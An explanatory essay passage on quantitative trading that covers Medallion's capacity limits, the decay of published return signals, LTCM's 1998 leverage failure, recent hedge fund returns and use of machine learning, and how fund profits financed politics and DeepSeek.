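According to The Wealth Advisor, Simons removed the last outside investors in 2005, after finding that returns would suffer if the fund grew too large. He told his interviewer that the model could never take over the market, because if it were the only trader it would have nobody to trade against.

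Renaissance offers outsiders other funds, which can take more money because they trade less often. Brown says the first was meant to match the return of the US stock market at lower risk. In 2020 the three outside funds lost 19%, 31% and 32%, according to BNN Bloomberg. Medallion gained 76% that year, according to a Medallion investor cited by Institutional Investor. The outside fund that lost 32% gained 15% in 2021, Business Insider reports, so $100 invested in it at the start of 2020 was worth about $78 two years later.

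The firm therefore had one of its best results and some of its worst in the same year. Its scientists were equally clever in both cases, so Medallion's success must have depended heavily on trading fast and at a limited size.

### How signals fade

Patterns in prices tend to weaken once people know about them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 signals that academic papers had reported to predict share returns. Compared with the original studies, trading on the signals earned 26% less on data from outside the study period and 58% less after publication.

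The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from data mining (testing many patterns and keeping those that happened to work). McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them. When these investors buy underpriced shares, they raise the price and remove part of the profit. Returns from the signals fell less in shares that are hard to trade, where a large fund can't use them easily.

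A machine that proposes patterns faster could make data mining worse. If it tests 10,000 worthless signals and accepts any whose result would occur by chance once in 100 tries, it will accept about 100. Lean can reject a mathematical prover's mistakes, but a trader has to wait for new prices to test a strategy. Suppose a strategy earns 5% a year on average and its annual return typically varies by 10 percentage points. It takes about 16 years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common test of whether a result is more than luck. Medallion could test its strategies much faster because it made so many short-term trades.

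### The failure of Long-Term Capital Management

Strong mathematics can also make losses larger if it gives people the confidence to borrow. John Meriwether, a former bond trader, opened Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund earned more than 40% after fees in each of 1995 and 1996.

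Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would converge. A newly issued US government bond, for example, often costs slightly more than a nearly identical one issued a few months earlier, because it is easier to sell. LTCM bought the cheaper bond, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed to make the profit worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own money and about $125 billion of debt. A fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its own money.

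LTCM relied on holding many trades that were unlikely to lose money at the same time. If 100 independent bets each typically gain or lose $1 million, the total typically moves by only $10 million. If the bets have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in step, the total typically moves by about $55 million. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors everywhere rushed to buy whatever was safest and easiest to sell. The gaps that LTCM had expected to close grew wider in many markets at once.

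LTCM lost 44% of its capital that month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing wider damage, organised a rescue in which 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion. They later got their money back with a modest profit as many of the gaps closed. LTCM may have been right about most of its individual trades, but its model was wrong about how they would move together, and it had borrowed too much to wait for the gaps to close.

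Renaissance had a similar scare in August 2007, when several quant funds sold the same kinds of shares at once. Brown thought prices had reached ridiculous levels and wanted to keep the firm's positions, but Simons and two others outvoted him and reduced them before prices recovered. Brown says the firm learned to keep enough money in reserve to wait for a recovery.

Borrowing did similar damage in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund that had bet heavily on companies that profit from AI. It lost 67% that month, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), and its leverage reportedly reached 400%. If that means its positions were worth four times its capital, a fall of about 17% in their value was enough to cause the loss. The fund had to sell most of its shares to repay its lenders, though its founder may still prove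 right about AI in the long run.

### Trading firms and AI today

Jane Street, which trades with its own money, had a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). That is more than five times Medallion's yearly profit in Zuckerman's account, though revenue is not profit. The fund returns in the table come from News Anyway and NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*, which rely mostly on unnamed insiders.

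| Firm | Fund | Return | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.E. Shaw | Composite | 18.5% | 2025 |
| AQR | Multistrategy | 19.6% | 2025 |
| Qube | Torus | About 18% | January to July 2026 |
| Two Sigma | Absolute Return Enhanced | 9% | January to July 2026 |
| Renaissance | Institutional Equities | 4.5% | January to July 2026 |

These are good results, but none is close to Medallion's average. They show no obvious jump since AI systems became strong mathematicians, although the best provers are too new to have affected most of these figures. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* covers a later month, but one good month could easily be luck.

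Bridgewater, a large investment firm, runs a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. The fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, while the firm's main fund gained 34%. The two funds may take different amounts of risk, so one year of returns can't show which method is better. Jane Street has moved from simple linear models to deep neural networks, according to *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the firm's own podcast, Signals and Threads. The episode lists the difficulties as limited data, a lot of noise and frequent changes in how markets behave.

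No trading firm seems to have announced a profit from a machine-proved theorem, but a firm that had made one would probably keep it secret. If all the large firms rent the same AI model, they are likely to find many of the same patterns, and the profits will shrink, as McLean and Pontiff's study found they did after patterns were published. An AI laboratory that kept its best model for its own trading could do better, at least until its trades became large enough to move prices.

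### What the money can buy

The owners of a quant fund can use its profits outside the market. Simons paid for research on autism and supplemented the salaries of thousands of mathematics and science teachers. He also gave large sums to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, while Mercer was Donald Trump's biggest financial supporter in 2016. Zuckerman suggests that Mercer was perhaps the individual most responsible for Trump's victory. This is hard to establish because many factors contributed to the result of a close election, but Mercer clearly had far more influence than an ordinary voter.

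The Chinese fund High-Flyer has had a more direct effect on technology. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, built the fund around machine learning with his partners. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. It used some of its profits to buy around 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. In 2023 Liang founded the AI company DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money and computers.

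In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones on several tests. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips. High-Flyer's trading had never affected world markets that much. But DeepSeek needed more than High-Flyer's money to build R1. It also needed good researchers and chips that were still legal to buy.

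Governments have kept their power over such firms, despite the firms' mathematical skill. In 2021 Simons and other Renaissance executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a US tax dispute, about as much as the firm made from trading in a typical year. In July 2025 India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from trading there and ordered it to hand over about $570 million, alleging market manipulation, which the firm denied.

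Trading is also a slow way to become rich if you start with a small sum. An AI system that began with $1 million and matched Medallion's 66% every year would need about 18 years to reach $10 billion. At twice that rate, it would need about 11 years. An AI company or a government that already has billions could skip those years but would face the capacity limit almost at once.
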